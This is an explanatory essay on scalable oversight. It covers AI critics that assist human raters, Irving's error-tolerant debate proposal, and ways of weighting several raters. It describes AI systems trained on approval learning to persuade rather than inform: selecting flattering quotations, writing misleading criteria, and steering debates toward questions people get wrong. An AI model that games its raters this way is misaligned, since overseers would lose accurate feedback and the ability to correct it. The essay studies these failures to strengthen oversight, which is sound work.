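An AI assistant that helps raters may also have learned to win approval. McAleese and colleagues trained their critics with RLHF, and Saunders and colleagues trained their model on data from the same pool of labellers it later helped. A critic that learns from raters' approval may find only the flaws they would recognise.

Suppose raters miss 40 out of 100 errors. A critic that finds half of those reduces the missed errors to 20, provided raters accept its criticism. A critic that learned only from errors raters had already noticed might find hardly any of the 40. A developer could reduce this problem by planting errors in answers and rewarding the critic for finding them, since that reward wouldn't depend on convincing anyone.

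Google DeepMind researchers warn in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that a rater who receives an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested simple suggestions from a model in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators on subjective tasks. The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster, and pulled their labels towards the model's. Models evaluated against those labels then appeared much more accurate.

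Even a list of criteria can mislead raters. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators picked the better of two answers 92% of the time using human-written criteria, but only 61% using criteria from a Gemini model. The test covered just 100 pairs, but it suggests that an assistant can do harm without giving a verdict, by directing attention to the wrong things. Showing raters evidence carries a similar risk if the assistant has learned to select quotations that make an answer look good. Jain and colleagues' assistant quoted web pages word for word, which prevented invented quotations but not selective ones.

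### Debate that tolerates some wrong answers

In theories of debate, the debaters often break a difficult question into many smaller ones, and people judge only the smallest. A few systematic human errors could then decide the debate. In a 2025 post for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Geoffrey Irving proposed a version of debate that should tolerate such errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

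One debater defends a claim and the other criticises it. The critic chooses a rule that marks up to a share ε of the questions. If the debate reaches a marked question, the critic can replace the human answer with any answer it likes. With ideal debaters, the defender can win only if its argument would survive errors on any such set of questions.

Suppose ε is 1%. An argument that depends on one human answer will fail if the critic marks that question. An argument with several independent lines of support can survive if the critic can't mark enough questions to break them all. A frozen copy of the critic would apply the rule so that it always treated the same question the same way, and testing it on sample questions would show whether it marked too many.

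Irving points out that the proposal doesn't specify which questions to count when measuring the share people get wrong. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters don't have to ask ordinary questions. A debater defending a false claim does best on questions people get wrong, so training on people's verdicts rewards steering the debate toward those questions. If half the questions in a debate came from that 1%, people would be wrong at least half the time.

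A critic allowed to mark 1% of ordinary questions could then rewrite half the answers in the debate, which might make even true claims impossible to defend. A commenter on the post had a related worry that the critic could mark every question relevant to one narrow topic, because these would be a tiny share of all questions. Measuring ε on the questions that trained debaters ask would avoid this mismatch, but it requires people to be reliable on whatever strange questions training produces.

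Choosing ε is also difficult. Developers could estimate it by having teams of experts spend longer on a sample of questions, though some questions have no answer that anyone can check. Another suggestion in the discussion is to raise ε until debates stop producing useful results, then lower it slightly. The resulting value would reflect what keeps the method useful rather than how often people are wrong. The proposal remains purely theoretical, and Irving is less sure how it would work with debaters of limited ability.

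### Combining several raters

In its research agenda, AISI asks whether developers could improve training by giving less weight to a rater's uncertain choices, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The agenda presents both as open questions and reports no results.

The reasoning is sound when raters make independent mistakes. The best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is then log(p/(1 − p)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and so outvotes two raters who are right 60% of the time, who get 0.4 each. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, even a simple majority vote raised accuracy by more than 5 percentage points.

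Incentive neglect makes raters' mistakes less independent, because training selects for features that fool many raters at once. If each rater has a 60% chance of accepting a particular misleading answer, a majority of three will accept it 65% of the time, and a majority of 25 will accept it 85% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence could make this worse, since an answer trained to look convincing also makes raters more confident. Agreement among raters isn't a strong sign that they are right either. When Shi and colleagues compared a correct committee verdict with an incorrect one, the correct verdict had more agreement only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

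Confidence weights would be more useful if they came from questions with known answers, especially questions shown with convincing wrong answers. A rater who was confident about those answers as well as ordinary ones would then lose influence. The pay scheme would have to reward raters for reporting doubt honestly, which the one in Wen and colleagues' programming task did not.

AISI also asks whether raters should discuss answers before rating them. Its agenda cites research in which discussion greatly improved groups' accuracy, although Carro and colleagues found no further gain when judges discussed the debates they had read. Discussion might help if one rater noticed an omission that the others could verify. But it could also spread a persuasive mistake, and would make the raters' errors less independent.

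Another option on AISI's list is to give raters more time per answer, but this means collecting fewer ratings for the same money. In theory, raters should decide quickly on very easy and very hard answers, where extra thought is unlikely to change their verdict, and spend more time on those in between. This is harder when the model is trained on approval, because raters may spend the least time on wrong answers that look easy to accept.
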